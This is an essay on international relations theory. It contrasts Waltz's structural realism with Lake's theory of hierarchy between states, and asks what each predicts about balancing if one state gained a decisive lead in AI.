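# Anarchy and Hierarchy in International Politics, and What Each Predicts if One State Gains Decisive AI Superiority

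## What anarchy, hierarchy and authority mean between states

In the study of international politics, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states. Because there is no world government, nearly all scholars accept that the world as a whole is anarchic. They disagree about how much anarchy explains. Structural realists, led by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), hold that anarchy and the distribution of power among states explain the main patterns of international politics. Hierarchy theorists, led by David Lake, another American political scientist, argue that some states hold authority over others and that this changes how states behave. The dispute bears on what other states would do if one state gained a lead in AI so large that none of them could resist it.

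### Sovereign states and the missing government

A sovereign state is a political body with a territory, a population and a government that claims the final say at home and recognises no superior abroad. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000, are both sovereign. Promises are easier to enforce inside a state than between states. If a builder in Lyon takes a deposit and never turns up, the customer can sue, a judge can order the money back, and bailiffs can seize the builder's van, all without the builder's consent. If France breaks a promise to Brazil, Brazil can complain, retaliate or look for allies. It can take the matter to the International Court of Justice only if France has accepted the court's jurisdiction, and even then the court has no bailiffs to enforce its judgment.

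The United Nations Security Council comes nearer to a government, since the UN Charter obliges member states to carry out its decisions. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and the Council has no troops except those that states lend it. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd (1999) grants that no central power enforces rules on states. But he argues that an international body becomes an authority to the extent that states accept it as legitimate, and that "anarchy" is then no longer the right word. Lake, more cautiously, calls the anarchy of the system as a whole a truism in *Regional hierarchy* (2009) and looks for authority in relations between individual states. Most of the disagreement between structural realists and hierarchy theorists is about those relations.

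Anarchy between states means the absence of a common ruler, not chaos. States still deliver one another's mail, respect one another's embassies and keep a great many treaties. Sexton (2021) reports in *A History of Anarchy, a Critique, and Apposite Alternatives* that the political scientist Jack Donnelly found scholars using the word for three different things: the absence of a ruler, of rule, and of rules. International politics plainly has rules, and neither side in the dispute needs the word to mean more than the absence of a ruler.

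### Where the term came from

Early writers on world affairs mostly used "anarchy" for disorder inside countries. Donnelly's list of examples from their books, *“Anarchy” in Early IR (1895–1945)*, includes John Bassett Moore in 1898 on Argentina after its war with Brazil, and Isaiah Bowman in 1921 on Ireland and India. Half the books on the list use the word no more than twice. A few writers applied it to relations between states. Benjamin Trueblood hoped in 1899 that a world state would end "international chaos and anarchy", and in 1911 David Jayne Hill wrote of "The Condition of International Anarchy", by which he meant a legal condition that could exist even when relations between states were polite.

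*The European Anarchy* (Dickinson, 1916) turned the phrase into an argument. G. Lowes Dickinson, a Cambridge scholar and pacifist, wanted to explain the First World War without blaming Germany alone. He traced the problem to the emergence of the sovereign state at the end of the fifteenth century. Where there is "no common law and no common force", he reasoned, even well-meaning governments cannot trust one another. They arm to prevent a war, but their arms frighten their neighbours and make the war more likely. Even when a particular state was the immediate offender, he blamed the lasting problem on the anarchy that all states maintain. He expected one state after another to reach for supremacy and the others to combine to stop it. He thought this could end only if one state gained an empire over the rest, as Rome once did, or if states agreed to set up a common law and a common authority.

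Scholars disagree about how much credit Dickinson deserves. According to Sexton, the realist John Mearsheimer says that Dickinson invented the concept of international anarchy, while Donnelly replies that Dickinson did not use it to explain how states behave. Hill's book shows that Dickinson did not coin the phrase. But Donnelly's reply seems too strong, because Dickinson does use anarchy to explain Britain's turn towards France and Russia before 1914. Given the European anarchy, he says, that turn "followed inevitably from the logic of the position".

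The word "anarchy" became central only after Waltz published *Theory of International Politics* in 1979. By Donnelly's count, which Sexton also reports, books in the field used "anarchy" and "anarchic" 6.9 times on average between 1895 and 1978, and 35.5 times on average after that. Dickinson had seen anarchy as an evil that states could cure, but Waltz treated it as one of two possible *ordering principles*, or rules for how the parts of a political system relate to one another. Under hierarchy, some parts have the right to command and others the duty to obey, as in the government of a country. Under anarchy, no part has the right to command any other. Waltz classed politics inside states as hierarchy and politics among states as anarchy.

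Critics have challenged the idea ever since. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz (2000) answered scholars who thought that anarchy, self-help and the balance of power were outdated. Duck of Minerva's *The New Hierarchy Studies* (2022), a recorded discussion between Lake and two other scholars, covers newer critics, some of whom would give anarchy a smaller place and others who would drop the concept altogether.

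### Power, influence and authority

Most of the argument depends on the difference between power, influence and authority, which ordinary speech blurs. A large boy on a school bus has *power* over a small one if he can make him give up his seat because the small boy is afraid of being hit. A friend has *influence* if she can persuade you to take the train to work by showing you that it is quicker, while you remain free to say no. A football referee has *authority* over a player he sends off. The player leaves, even if he is stronger than the referee and sure that the decision is wrong, because he accepts that the referee has the right to send him off.

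Hannah Arendt's *What Is Authority?* makes similar distinctions. People confuse authority with force, she wrote, because both produce obedience, but a ruler who has to use force has lost authority. Authority also differs from persuasion, which works by argument between equals, because people with authority don't have to win an argument before others obey them.

*Authority* (2007), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Governance, defines authority as "the right to command obedience". In Lake's account, if A has authority over B, then A has a right to issue certain commands, B has a duty to comply where possible, and A has a further right to enforce the command if B does not. Arendt holds that the use of force shows that authority has failed, whereas Lake holds that punishment can be part of authority, so long as the people under it generally accept the ruler's right to punish. Lake's version is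 easier to apply to real governments, all of which jail some people without losing their authority over everyone else. But when a strong state punishes a disobedient neighbour, an observer cannot tell whether it is exercising authority or plain coercion without knowing how the other neighbours regard the punishment.

Philosophers usually also ask whether a ruler's authority is justified. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being justified in issuing and enforcing commands, being able to impose duties on people, and having a right to rule. Scholars of international politics mostly leave the moral question aside. When Hurd calls a rule legitimate, he means only that some state believes it ought to obey the rule, not that the rule is just. Authority between states is likewise a matter of what the weaker party accepts, so even a thoroughly unjust state can have it.

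Beliefs of this kind are hard to observe. Hurd lists three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that the rule is legitimate. A government that lets a stronger neighbour veto its alliances might fear an invasion, want the cheap oil it gets in return, or think the neighbour is entitled to a say. It probably has more than one reason. Hurd offers an indirect test. If obedience rests on coercion, the strong party should have to spend enormous sums on surveillance and enforcement, and compliance should be low when it is not watching. Obedience that continues without heavy spending or supervision needs another explanation, although self-interest would have to be ruled out before attributing it to legitimacy.

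*Hierarchy* between states is a relation in which a *dominant state* has authority over a *subordinate state*, and the subordinate state accepts that authority. The authority may cover only a few of the subordinate state's actions. In Lake's example, a subordinate state may accept that the dominant state can forbid it to ally with third parties, but deny that the dominant state can order it into a war. The more actions the authority covers, the more hierarchical the relation. Fully sovereign states, which no outsider may command in anything, are at one end of Lake's scale, and empires are near the other.

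Some scholars use "hierarchy" more loosely, for any ranking of states by wealth, strength or prestige. Structural realists have always said that states are unequal, so such rankings don't contradict their theory. McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon (2018) therefore argue in *Beyond anarchy* that only hierarchies of governance, in which one actor governs another, challenge the picture of states under anarchy. A country can have the world's largest economy, for example, without any other country feeling bound to obey it.

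### Strong states and the responses to them

A state's *capabilities* are its material means of power, such as arms, wealth, population and technology. *Unipolarity* is a distribution of capabilities with only one great power. A system with two is bipolar, and one with more is multipolar. A *middle power*, such as Canada or South Korea, has substantial capabilities but cannot match the strongest states alone. These terms describe how capabilities are distributed, not which states have the right to command others, so a unipolar world could contain a great deal of hierarchy or almost none.

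*Balancing* is countering a stronger state, either by building up one's own strength (internal balancing) or by making alliances (external balancing). Before 1914 Britain did both, building warships and relying increasingly on France and Russia as the German navy grew. External balancing can be hard to recognise from the text of an agreement. Dickinson pointed out that the British agreements of 1904 and 1907 settled colonial questions in places like Egypt, Morocco and Persia and did not mention attack or defence. The German government nevertheless saw the new grouping as a menace.

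*Bandwagoning* is joining the stronger side because doing so seems safer or more advantageous. A subordinate state also lines up behind a stronger one, but a state that bandwagons has no obligation to stay if its calculation changes. *Hedging* is cooperating with a strong state while keeping the means to do without it, as when a country buys a larger ally's aircraft but keeps its own aircraft factories open. A *preventive war* is one that a state begins to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A pre-emptive war answers an attack that seems about to happen.) Dickinson thought that anarchy made the temptation to start preventive wars permanent, since some government would always prefer to fight now rather than later on worse terms.

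### Decisive AI superiority

*Decisive AI superiority* is a lead in AI large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Writers on AI usually call this a "decisive strategic advantage". A state would fall short of it if it could defeat any single rival but not a coalition, or if rivals could copy its systems before it had used them. Whether any state could reach such a position is in dispute, not least because it is unclear whether better AI could neutralize another country's nuclear weapons.

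The definition also covers only power. A state that can impose its will on every other state may not have authority over them, because they may not accept its right to give orders. It may not govern them either. It might conquer and rule them as Rome did, which is Dickinson's first way out of anarchy, or it might leave their governments in place and interfere only when something mattered to it.

### The two claims

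Structural realists hold that no authority stands above states, so each must provide for its own survival. In their view, this makes states *like units*, autonomous bodies that face the same tasks and differ only in capability. When one state becomes much stronger than the rest, structural realists expect the others to balance against it sooner or later.

Hierarchy theorists hold that some states have real authority over others, even though no authority stands above all states. That authority may cover few of a subordinate state's actions or many. These theorists expect a subordinate state to behave differently from one under no other state's authority, and in particular to follow the dominant state where a structural realist would expect it to balance against that state.

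Both sides agree that there is no world government, so that fact cannot decide between these claims. Only what states do can distinguish them, and much of that behaviour fits both. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, found that states in hierarchical relationships spend a significantly smaller share of their economies on defence than other states do. Subordinates who trust a protector would be expected to do this, but a structural realist can argue that any sensible government saves money when a stronger one is willing to pay, without any sense of duty. More telling evidence comes from situations in which the two accounts predict different behaviour, such as when weaker states had a real chance to combine against a strong one, or when a dominant state lost the means to punish those who left. Finding such situations requires examining particular cases to see what the weaker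 states did.

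## Waltz's argument that anarchy makes states alike and makes them balance

Waltz wanted to explain why relations between states had changed so little over the centuries, even though very different kinds of government had conducted them. Monarchies, parliaments and party committees had made the same kinds of alliances and fought over the same kinds of things. In chapters 5 and 6 of *Theory of International Politics*, he attributed this to the structure of the international system, meaning how states are positioned relative to one another, regardless of what each is like inside. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* puts the book in the same tradition as Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which derives the need for a sovereign from a few claims about human beings. Waltz also started from very few premises, and tried to derive how states would act with no sovereign and little prospect of one.

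### The three parts of a structure

Waltz defined a political structure by its ordering principle, the functions of its units and the distribution of capabilities among them. Describing the French government requires all three. Its ordering principle is hierarchy, since the cabinet can instruct the ministries. Its units have different functions; the finance ministry collects taxes and the navy patrols the sea. They also have different capabilities. For example, the culture minister has little bargaining power over the budget.

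Waltz thought the structure of the international system could be defined by two things, its ordering principle and the distribution of capabilities among states. The ordering principle is anarchy, so no authority can assign one state to grow the world's food and another to defend everybody. States could agree on such a division of labour themselves, but each would then depend on others for something it could not live without, and nobody could make them deliver. The French navy doesn't need to grow wheat because the French state will make sure its sailors eat, but a country without an army has to trust its neighbours. So nearly every state that can afford them keeps its own soldiers, tax collectors, courts and police. Because functions hardly vary from state to state, they cannot explain why one period of international politics differs from another, and Waltz therefore dropped them from the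 definition. The structure can then change only if hierarchy replaces anarchy or if capabilities shift from some states to others.

This is why he called states like units, alike "in the tasks that they face". Denmark and India both defend borders, raise revenue and keep order, though India does so for more than two hundred times as many people. Waltz thought the same fear of dependence held back trade. Two states might both gain from a deal, but each has to worry that the other will gain more and use the extra wealth to harm it later.

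There are exceptions, such as Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948 and has survived without one. Waltz's answer to such cases was that it would be as ridiculous to base a theory of international politics on Malaysia and Costa Rica as to base a theory of competition among large firms on the small ones. That is reasonable if the question is what great powers do. But most states are not great powers, and hierarchy theorists find most of their evidence among these other states.

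### Markets, survival and imitation

Waltz took from economics the idea that a structure can form without anyone designing it. Suppose five bakeries in a town each cut their prices to win customers. All five end up with thin profits, which none of them wanted, and no bakery can escape by raising its prices on its own. Their choices have created a market that now constrains them. Waltz thought the international system arises the same way. Each state looks after itself, and together they create a situation in which each must keep doing so.

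Waltz also simplified motives as economists do. Economists assume that firms maximise profit, though they know that some owners care more about a quiet life. Waltz assumed that states seek to survive. He granted that some might value other things more, and might even choose to merge with a neighbour, but a state that wants anything else generally has to exist first. Prichard (2024), in *Kenneth Waltz's Kantian moral philosophy*, stresses that Waltz simplified deliberately. Waltz rejected what he called the "inductivist illusion", the belief that facts explain themselves, and held that a theory has to idealise before it can explain anything. To refute him, a critic therefore has to show that the assumption leads to wrong conclusions about how states in general behave, and a single example of a government gambling with its survival is not enough.

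Waltz differed from the older realist Hans Morgenthau in assuming that states seek survival. Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) describes Morgenthau as believing that statesmen always strive for more power and as treating power as an end in itself. Waltz saw power as a means to survival, since a state with too little can invite attack and a state with too much can lead its neighbours to arm and combine against it.

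Competition then makes states more alike. When one baker installs a cheaper oven, the others copy it or go out of business. Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 with the help of a general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in advance. The main continental powers and Japan soon copied it. Britain and the United States were slower, which Waltz attributed to their greater distance from the competition. States also become more alike in their diplomacy. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 expecting to dispense with ordinary foreign policy. By 1922 they were attending a conference in Genoa in formal dress, and during the conference they signed a treaty with Germany, a capitalist state as isolated as Soviet Russia.

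Waltz saw that the analogy between states and firms is weak in one respect, because few states die while firms often go bankrupt. If elimination is rare, it can't explain much of the similarity among states, so imitation must explain most of it. But governments copy one another for many reasons, including fashion and prestige, and a country may adopt a general staff or a finance ministry because respectable countries have one. The similarity of states is therefore weaker evidence for Waltz's mechanism than it looks. The analogy also understates the danger states face. Bakers compete under laws that stop them from burning down one another's shops, whereas Waltz described international politics as "more nearly a realm in which anything goes".

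### Why weaker states should combine

Balance-of-power politics will prevail, Waltz claimed, wherever two conditions hold: the order is anarchic, and the units in it wish to survive. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody stands above states to rescue one that is losing.
2. Each state wishes to survive.
3. Each must therefore rely on its own efforts and on whatever help others choose to give.
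4. A state much stronger than the rest could conquer or coerce them, and they have no way to hold it to a promise of restraint.
5. States that see this danger build up their own strength or ally with others who share it.
6. States that neglect the danger suffer for it, and the rest learn from their example.
7. Large imbalances therefore tend to shrink, whether or not any government wanted a balance.

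Waltz expected states to restore a balance of power, in one way or another, after it was upset, but he did not expect a balance to last. He thought two states were enough for balancing, because two great powers with no worthwhile allies to recruit can still balance each other by competing to build up their own strength.

Waltz's argument from anarchy and the wish to survive assumes that the strong state can do harm and that the others are unsure of its intentions. If they knew it would leave them alone, those two conditions would give them no reason to arm. The argument also has to assume that resistance is safer than submission, because a state that wants only to survive might do so comfortably under a stronger state's protection. Waltz considers submission riskier because the protector can change its mind.

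Waltz best illustrates this logic by contrasting states with politicians competing for their party's nomination. The politicians may combine for a while to block the front-runner, but once one of them looks certain to win, most of the others rush to support that person. Losing does them little harm, because the winner may give them jobs and the law protects them if not. Among states, the winner could threaten everyone else's survival, so each state would like to win but, if it cannot, would much rather that nobody did. Waltz concluded that secondary states, if free to choose, join the weaker side, where their help counts for more and they are safer. He cited the Greek historian Thucydides on the Peloponnesian War, in which the smaller cities treated the stronger Athens as the tyrant and Sparta as the liberator.

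Waltz attached a proviso to this. The weaker side is safer only if the coalition becomes strong enough to deter or resist an attack.

### Three states with invented strengths

Suppose the world has three states, A, B and C, with strengths of 40, 35 and 25. B and C together have 60, so they can hold off A if they stay together. C could instead join A, giving them 65 against B's 35. But if A and C defeated B and divided its strength equally, A would end with 57.5 and C with 42.5. If B and C defeated A and did the same, B would have 55 and C 45. C therefore does slightly better with the weaker partner even if there is a war. More importantly, an alliance between B and C may prevent the war, since A can see that it would lose. C also has more bargaining power with B, because B cannot match A without C, while A is already stronger than B and might not need C's help.

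If A, B and C instead have strengths of 60, 25 and 15, B and C together have only 40 and cannot outweigh A. C gains little by joining B, and A may punish it for trying. Under Waltz's proviso, C has no good reason to join the weaker side, so siding with A would not contradict his theory.

In this second world, the theory still predicts that B and C will keep their own armed forces as far as A allows, avoid depending on A for anything vital, invest in growing stronger, and welcome any new power that might join them. It also predicts that they will turn against A when the odds improve. How soon that happens depends on growth rates. To draw level, B and C need their combined strength to rise by half relative to A's, which takes about 14 years if it gains 3 percent a year on A and about 41 years if it gains 1 percent. Because the theory allows either result, it can't predict much about the next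 decade.

The arithmetic assumes that strengths add up, which they rarely do. Allies quarrel, and each may hope that the other will do most of the fighting. But defence may also be easier than conquest, so that 40 is enough to hold off 60. Nuclear weapons make this very plausible, because a country that can destroy a few of an attacker's cities may be safe even if it is much weaker overall.

A could also stop the others from growing, perhaps by inspecting their factories, breaking up their alliances and destroying any weapon that worried it. Waltz's statement of the theory seems to exclude this case, because it requires that no superior agent can deny states whatever means they think will serve them. If A could do that to everyone indefinitely, balancing would stop. Defenders could say that the theory's conditions no longer held, and Waltz accepted in 2000 that a theory no longer applies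 when the conditions it assumed have changed. But they would then have to admit that enough capability in one state can end the kind of politics the theory describes, even if no other state has accepted A's right to rule.

### Why only two kinds of order

Waltz held that anarchy and hierarchy are the only two ordering principles, though many readers have thought of them as the ends of a scale with real systems somewhere in between. He accepted that all societies are mixed. A country's government may fail to control a province where armed gangs fight one another as states do, and states sometimes set up bodies with a little authority over them. In his view, the country is still a hierarchy and the international system is still anarchic despite these exceptions.

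Waltz also accepted that some cases are hard to classify. Between the 1920s and the 1940s China had a recognised government, but warlords, Nationalists, Communists and Japanese invaders all held parts of the country, and observers could reasonably have called its politics either domestic or international. Waltz thought such cases didn't justify another category. Every classification has a few, and a theorist who adds a category for each one ends up describing the world instead of explaining it. A few borderline cases don't invalidate a distinction, but his argument works only if they are few, and critics such as Lake and Donnelly deny that they are.

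Waltz's other, more ambitious defence was that whatever authority appears among states "quickly reduces" to an expression of capability. On this view, the leader of an alliance gives orders because it is strong, and can no longer do so once it loses that strength. Waltz asserted this more than he argued for it. Hierarchy theorists need to overturn this claim more than any other, because if it is true, authority adds nothing to an explanation that already includes capability. Historians can at least check whether deference fades soon after the power behind it does, as the claim implies it should.

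Waltz thought anarchy had virtues as well as drawbacks. In a part of chapter 6 called "The Virtues of Anarchy", he warned against trying to replace it with a world government. Such a government would need great resources to manage its members, and states with so little in common would be unwilling to supply them. The stronger the government became, the more it would matter who controlled it, and the harder the members would fight for control. The prospect of world government would therefore be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". He pointed out that the deadliest wars of the century after Napoleon's defeat took place inside states. The Taiping Rebellion in China may have killed as many as 20 million people, and the American Civil War killed about 600,000.

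Prichard argues that Waltz meant anarchy partly as an ideal to guide statesmen, under which states would be free to develop in their own ways while nuclear weapons kept them from fighting. That would explain Waltz's notorious view that the spread of nuclear weapons could do good. Waltz's warning that world government could lead to civil war is most convincing where states join more or less as equals and then compete to run it, and less so where one state is already too strong for anyone to fight it for control.

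### How Mearsheimer and Walt changed the argument

Structural realists disagree about how much power states seek. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest of John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), describes the disagreement as whether states "satisfice", stopping once they feel reasonably secure, or maximise, seeking more power until they dominate. Waltz held that a sensible state stops, because further expansion provokes other states. His position is called defensive realism, and Mearsheimer's offensive realism.

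Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions: the system is anarchic, great powers have some ability to attack one another, no state can be certain of another's intentions, survival is the main goal, and states act rationally. He concludes that a great power never knows how much strength will be enough, today or in twenty years, and so should take every good opportunity to gain more. The safest position is hegemony, in which no other state could put up a serious fight. He thinks worldwide hegemony is practically impossible because armies cannot easily conquer across oceans, so a great power can realistically hope to dominate only its own region. He allows one unlikely exception, a state with clear-cut nuclear superiority, which is the closest case in his book to decisive AI superiority.

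Gowan argues in *A Calculus of Power* that Mearsheimer breaks most sharply with Waltz by rejecting the idea that the system tends towards equilibrium. In Mearsheimer's account, threatened states do balance, but often slowly, because each would rather pass the buck to another, so an ambitious state may gain a good deal before the others stop it. His premises may not require so much ambition, though. Slenzok (2025) argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that the theory can be logically valid or true to the world, but not both. The objection seems at least partly right to me. Uncertainty about others is a reason to want a margin of safety, but if grabbing more power turns potential friends into enemies, a frightened and rational state may well decide against it.

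Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not power alone. How threatening a state is depends on its power, how near it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive it seems. Canada borders a far stronger country and doesn't arm against it, while a weaker but hostile neighbour can alarm a whole region. Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found balancing much more common than bandwagoning. He expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states with no useful allies, which is C's position when A has 60. His theory fits more of the evidence than Waltz's but is less simple. It relies partly on aggressive intentions, which are not part of the system's structure, and a scholar who already knows which alliances formed can too easily conclude that the states they opposed must have seemed threatening.

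### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) grounds the argument in the nature of politics. People disagree about first principles, and reasoning together does not always bring them closer. Governments keep most of these disagreements from turning deadly at home, but a state's friend may later become its enemy. In 1945 the United States was fighting alongside China against Japan, and within five years China was its enemy and Japan its friend. Mearsheimer argues that war between great powers is so terrible that even a small chance of it will keep leaders preparing for it. He does not claim that such a war is likely or that great powers rarely cooperate.

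Mearsheimer also defines survival as more than a state's bare existence. A state survives if it keeps its territory, people and resources and can still decide its own domestic and foreign policy. This helps the argument for balancing, because a state that becomes another's obedient client has lost part of what it was trying to protect. But it also exposes the argument to more counterexamples. If states willingly let another state decide some of their foreign policy, as Lake believes they do, they are giving up part of their survival in Mearsheimer's sense. Mearsheimer himself writes that states have no night watchman to call on, and yet that the American security umbrella "effectively guarantees peace in Europe". He could reply that a protector who may leave is not a night watchman, but Europeans behaved for decades as though they had one.

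In *Correspondence* (Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues 2026), Stacie Goddard, Paul MacDonald and Daniel Nexon object to the weight Mearsheimer puts on war, pointing out that most competition for power involves no direct use of force. Before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it had competed with the West over Ukraine for years, almost entirely through aid, trade talks and propaganda. Since Mearsheimer calls great-power war unlikely, they conclude that its "shadow" can have many different effects or few. He answered that leaders can give war a great deal of attention even when it is unlikely. That is true but does not fully answer the objection, because leaders who worry about war might arm, appease, trade or look for a protector, and anarchy alone does not determine which.

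Mearsheimer made the claim stronger still in his next article, *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), which surveys great-power competition since 1800. He writes, "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" (quoted in India's World's summary of the article). He finds competition under every distribution of power except when there was only one great power, though the level of violence varied. Nine great-power wars took place between 1800 and 1945, while the Americans and Soviets never fought each other directly.

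### What would count against the theory

Critics have long complained that no evidence could refute Waltz's theory. Waltz predicted outcomes and left the policies of particular states to other theories. He also gave no date by which a balance must form, so his supporters can count any balance as confirmation and explain its absence by saying that more time is needed. The political scientist John Vasquez added in 1997 that realists kept amending the balancing proposition whenever the evidence went against it.

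Waltz conceded in 1979 that it is hard to say any given distribution of power falsifies his theory, because the theory predicts only a loose and shifting condition of balance. He denied that it should explain each move a state makes, any more than the theory of gravitation should explain the path of a falling leaf. But the theory of gravitation is easier to test, because a physicist can drop the leaf in a vacuum and predict to a fraction of a second when it will land.

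The distinction between outcomes and policies also protects Waltz's theory from counterevidence less than it might seem to. Balances form because some states arm or make alliances, so if states that could together match the strongest one did neither over a long period, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Waltz himself suggested looking for states that balance despite strong domestic reasons not to. The 1894 alliance between France and Russia is a good example. The tsar despised republics, but when a French fleet visited in 1891, he stood bareheaded for the Marseillaise, a revolutionary song that his own police suppressed.

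Waltz's prediction that a balance will return has no date, which makes it harder to test but not impossible. Suppose that a supporter of Waltz gives a balance a 30 percent chance of returning in any decade, and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. The probability of five decades without a balance would be about 17 percent on the first view and 77 percent on the second, so that outcome would favour the sceptic by more than four to one. Evidence can count against an undated prediction in this way only if its supporters are willing to name a rate, which Waltz never did.

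A more awkward problem is that realists disagree about the facts that go into the prediction. Mearsheimer counts three great powers today, the United States, China and Russia. Rajesh Rajagopalan, in the 2026 correspondence, counts only two, because Russia's economy is about 7 percent the size of America's. Mearsheimer replied that Russia could put up a serious fight against the strongest state, but acknowledged that scholars have no agreed definition of a great power. Realists who agree on the count may still expect different alignments. Mearsheimer ranks the United States first, China a close second and Russia third, much like A, B and C at 40, 35 and 25. The simple rule then predicts that Russia will join China against the United States, as it has done. Yet India's World reports that Mearsheimer calls this alignment an anomaly, because he would have expected Russia to join the Americans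 against China. The alignment is not strong evidence for structural realism if one structural realist can count it as a success while another has to explain it away.

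## The argument that authority between states varies

Waltz counted international politics as anarchic because nobody governs the world. Lake agrees that nobody does, but thinks most scholars wrongly infer from this that no state can be subject to another. That inference is a fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. Nobody is in charge of a playground with no teacher, but a girl playing there may be in charge of her little brother.

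The mistake is easy to make because "no authority above states" can mean either that no state has authority over *all* the others or that no state has authority over *any* other. The absence of a world government establishes only the first. One member of the United Nations could have some authority over a hundred of the other 192 without being a world government.

Logic can't show that such authority exists, of course. To find out, someone has to look at the pairs.

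### Authority without a law behind it

Lake blames the oversight on a *formal-legal* conception of authority, in which a ruler gets authority from a lawful institution that already exists. His example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, an action film star who became governor of California, with all the rights of that office, by winning a recall election under California's constitution. There is no constitution above states that could give one of them authority over another, so under this conception hierarchy between states is impossible by definition.

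Lake's alternative is *relational* authority, which grows out of an exchange. The dominant state provides a social order, meaning security against violence, some assurance that property won't be constantly open to challenge, and an expectation that people will keep their promises. The subordinate state obeys the commands this order requires and comes to see them as rightful. Lake takes the idea from social contract theories of the state. It has a clear advantage over the legal view, because the earliest rulers can't have received their authority from a law when nobody yet had the authority to make one.

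Lake argues that both sides come to believe the dominant state has special responsibilities for order and may therefore make certain demands. Without that belief, a small state that followed a large one's orders in return for protection would just be making a purchase, much as a restaurant buys fish from a fishmonger every week without either having authority over the other. A customer leaves when a better offer comes along, but a subordinate state is expected to comply even with a particular order that hurts its interests, because it thinks it owes compliance under the arrangement as a whole. The arrangement must still be worth having. If the dominant state fails to protect its subordinates, Lake expects them to stop regarding its authority as legitimate.

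Lake also makes the unusual choice of treating the dominant state's bargain as one with the subordinate state's citizens rather than with their government. If a foreign state's army keeps a dictator in office but most of his people reject that state's right to give orders, it has no authority in Lake's sense, even if the dictator carries out every instruction. This choice fits the idea of legitimacy well, but it makes hierarchy harder to detect, since historians usually know far more about what a government did than about what its people thought of the foreigners behind it.

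### From five actions to eight

Lake treats hierarchy as a matter of degree, which depends on how many of state B's actions state A can rightfully command. In his example, A at first has authority only over B's actions 1 to 5. To make the numbers concrete, suppose A may forbid B to (1) ally with third countries, (2) host their troops, (3) buy their weapons, (4) build nuclear weapons or (5) attack a neighbour. A's hierarchy over B increases when its authority expands to actions 1 to 8, so that A may also require B to (6) send troops to A's wars, (7) join A's trade sanctions and (8) keep an army of a certain size.

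In the example, both states' armies and economies might be the same size as before. Waltz defined a structure by its ordering principle and its distribution of capabilities, and neither has changed here. But Lake would say the relation between A and B has changed a good deal, and he expects B to behave differently as a result.

He keeps separate scales for security and economic relations, with names for some of the points along them.

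| A's authority over B | In security | In economic policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full sovereignty | Full sovereignty |
| A may bar B from dealing with other potential great powers | Sphere of influence | Economic zone |
| A regulates broad areas of B's policy | Protectorate | Economic dependency |
| A regulates a broad range of both | Empire | Empire |

A country can be a protectorate in its defence and quite independent in its trade. At the far end of the range of authority, beyond any ordinary empire, the subordinate state would have no right to decide anything.

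Counting actions is an imperfect way to measure authority. Authority over whether B goes to war matters more than authority over its radio frequencies, and a scholar can turn one action into ten by describing it more finely. The comparison in Lake's example holds despite these problems because the list of eight actions includes the original five. But if A commands one country on alliances and bases and another on tariffs and currency, nobody can say which is more subordinate without judging which actions matter more.

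Lake treats authority between states as a quantity, which avoids Waltz's main complaint about adding a new type for every awkward case. His account can be tested by checking whether states' behaviour changes as the amount of authority does.

### Whether "anarchy" explains anything

Helen Milner attacked Waltz's sharp division between anarchy and hierarchy some years before Lake developed his account. In *The Assumption of Anarchy in International Relations Theory* (1991), she called anarchy an ambiguous concept with at least two meanings, a lack of order and a lack of government. Most scholars of world politics mean a lack of government, but government is itself hard to define. If it requires a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, many countries' governments have not qualified. Milner concluded that hierarchy comes in degrees both inside states and between them.

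Some modern cases support her. For decades Lebanon's government shared its territory with Hezbollah, an armed movement that many observers thought stronger than the national army. In 2021 the European Union's top court ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day for ignoring one of its rulings, and the European Commission collected the money by withholding EU funds due to Poland. Here an international court's penalty was easier to enforce on a government than the Lebanese government's decisions were to enforce on Hezbollah.

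Milner also thought the division did harm, because it separated the study of international politics from the study of politics in general and encouraged scholars to treat all states as the same. She wanted to combine anarchy with interdependence, meaning that each state's ability to get what it wants depends on what the others decide. Waltz could have accepted part of this, since firms in his market analogy also depend on one another's choices, and Milner said that interdependence is neither harmony nor the opposite of anarchy. He would have had more trouble accepting her claim that hierarchy comes in degrees.

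Jack Donnelly makes a more radical objection. In *Ordering Principles*, a chapter of his book on the structures of international societies, Donnelly (2023) argues that neither anarchy nor hierarchy is an ordering principle at all. Calling a system "anarchic" means that it has no ruler, which rules out some structures without specifying one. "Hierarchic" is no better, in Donnelly's view, because it is a leftover category for everything that isn't anarchic. It means that a system has some ranking and some division of labour, but doesn't specify what kind. Most international systems have both and also lack a ruler, so they are anarchic and hierarchical at once. Donnelly concludes that Waltz was wrong to look for a single ordering principle of international politics.

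He is probably right that the absence of a ruler doesn't by itself determine how states are arranged. But this weakens Waltz's classification more than his argument for balancing. That argument requires only that states are frightened and have nobody to rescue them, which could be true in a system with many kinds of ranking. Evidence that some states do have a protector whose orders they accept would weaken the balancing argument.

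### Narrow and broad hierarchy

Donnelly's concept of hierarchy is much broader than Lake's. *Hierarchies in World Politics* (Bially Mattern and Zarakol, 2016) reviews the growing literature and finds that some scholars use the word narrowly, as Lake does, to mean legitimate authority, while others use it for any organised inequality, including inequalities of race, class or prestige. Bially Mattern and Zarakol see promise in the broad approach because it covers actors other than states, sometimes ranking different kinds of actors together, and so could explain world politics as a whole rather than just relations between governments.

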